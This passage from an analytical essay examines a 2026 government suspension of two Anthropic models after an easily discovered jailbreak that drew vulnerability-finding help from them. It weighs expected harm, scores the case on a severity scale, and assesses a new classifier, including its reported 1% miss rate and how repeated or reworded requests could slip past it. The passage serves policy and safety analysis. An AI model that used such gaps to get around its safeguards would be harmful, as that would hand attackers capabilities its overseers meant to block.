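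Both sides could therefore have been partly right. The researchers obtained ordinary results, but the same request might have produced something worse on harder code.

### What an easy jailbreak proves when the uplift is disputed

Discovering this jailbreak took almost no skill, since a programmer could stumble on it during a normal day's work, and reproducing it took no more. An attacker would still need some subject skill to obtain the target's code, pick out the flaws that matter and turn them into an attack.

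Under the expected-harm formula, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no harm, however many people can use it. A jailbreak's low skill requirement therefore shows only that any uplift it provides will reach many people quickly.

The ease of a jailbreak can still be a reason to act before anyone has measured the uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measurement takes a week. If the uplift turns out to be real, an easy jailbreak would do 100 units of harm in that week, and one that only specialists can reproduce would do 1 unit. Suspending the model for the week would do 5 units of harm to its users, including defenders.

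| Chance that the uplift is real | Expected harm from waiting, easy jailbreak | Expected harm from waiting, hard jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 units | 0.1 units |
| 1% | 1 unit | 0.01 units |

Only the easy jailbreak with a 10% chance of real uplift justifies a suspension. The government's case fits this description if officials had good reason to think the jailbreak might unlock Mythos-level abilities. Anyone with the Amazon report could have quickly gathered some evidence on this by running the same code through other public models, and Anthropic had done so by the evening of the order. Anthropic's result should have lowered the officials' estimate considerably, but not to zero, because the test material was so easy.

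I think a pause of a few days to test the technique on harder code would have been defensible. The order lasted 18 days, which is more difficult to justify on the public evidence.

### A score on the CJS scale

Anthropic and partners including Amazon drafted the CJS scale only after the government had acted. Scoring the case on it can help show where the two sides disagreed, but not which side was right.

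The table uses 0 to 4 points for every axis, as in the earlier examples. The scores are my own illustration, not official ones.

| Axis | If weaker models do the same | If the gain is slight | If it opens Mythos-level abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 4 | 4 |
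| Result | CJS-0 | 9 of 16 points | 15 of 16 points |

Ease of weaponization gets 3 points instead of 4 because the researchers needed several manual steps after the model's answer. Discoverability gets the maximum because so many programmers ask models to fix their code. An analyst who treated Amazon's report as secret might have scored discoverability 0 on the Thursday, but that score would have been out of date on Friday, when Anthropic described the request in general terms in its statement. Moussouris published the wording soon afterwards, but the model was offline by then, so attackers couldn't use the wording against it.

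The two axes that reflect ease get the same points in both columns where they count. The dispute was entirely about the other two.

Anthropic argued in June that a jailbreak without uplift shouldn't matter. A month later, it published a scale that automatically gives such a jailbreak the lowest level. The rule is sensible for the reasons given earlier, but it isn't independent support for Anthropic's argument, because the company wrote the rule after making the argument.

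### The return of the models and the new classifier

Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use it again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the danger lay in who might use the model, because the government could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

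Lutnick withdrew the order for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train the classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure comes from Anthropic. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". It doesn't say that the researchers measured or confirmed the figure.

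The figure also covers only the technique in the report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles different wordings or other ways of getting the same information. Even a 1% failure rate matters when an attacker can easily repeat the request, although Anthropic's monitoring might detect a long run of blocked requests.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users see a notice and get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, so an attacker who repeated Amazon's test might lose very little. The new classifier is useful mainly if Fable 5 would have found flaws in harder code that Opus 4.8 misses, which would mean that the government's fear was justified and Anthropic's account was incomplete.

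Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been correct about the side effects but, if Anthropic's figure is right, too pessimistic about blocking the specific technique. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms but didn't publish how many there were, so outsiders can't weigh them against the benefit.

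That drawback came on top of a safety margin that was already wider than in any earlier launch. According to the open letter, security professionals joked on release day about how strict Fable 5's protections were.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick withdrew the order on the basis of several commitments by Anthropic, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The company agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on the release of current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

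Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It said it would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help develop a voluntary industry standard.

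These terms should make a repeat of the 90-minute deadline less likely, because officials can test a model before the public has it. But none of the known terms specifies how easy a jailbreak must be, or how much it must help an attacker, before the government may act again. Anthropic could therefore lose permission to offer a model over another jailbreak that it considers trivial.

Other developers face the same uncertainty. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for early access (S&P Global, 2026).

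### What remains unknown

It isn't clear why Amazon tested the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. It is also not known what the other companies told officials. CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, so officials may have seen evidence that neither Moussouris nor Anthropic has described.

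The jailbreak may also not have been the main reason for the order. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after a disagreement over which foreign companies could use Mythos. If the jailbreak was not the main reason, the case provides little evidence of how much weight officials gave to how little skill it required.

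Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments are the job of CAISI, and the order had not gone through a review by other departments. He didn't say what the evaluation had found.

Four members of the House had asked Lutnick for that information on 18 June. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, and asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all of them against one standard. The answers would do much to settle the dispute over uplift, but Kessler didn't supply them in his testimony a month later.

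No public letter or statement by the officials mentions a severity rating. They may have used one internally, but Anthropic wrote on 30 June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at one stage demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. A severity rating would have been pointless under that standard, because every jailbreak would count as a failure, however much effort it took.
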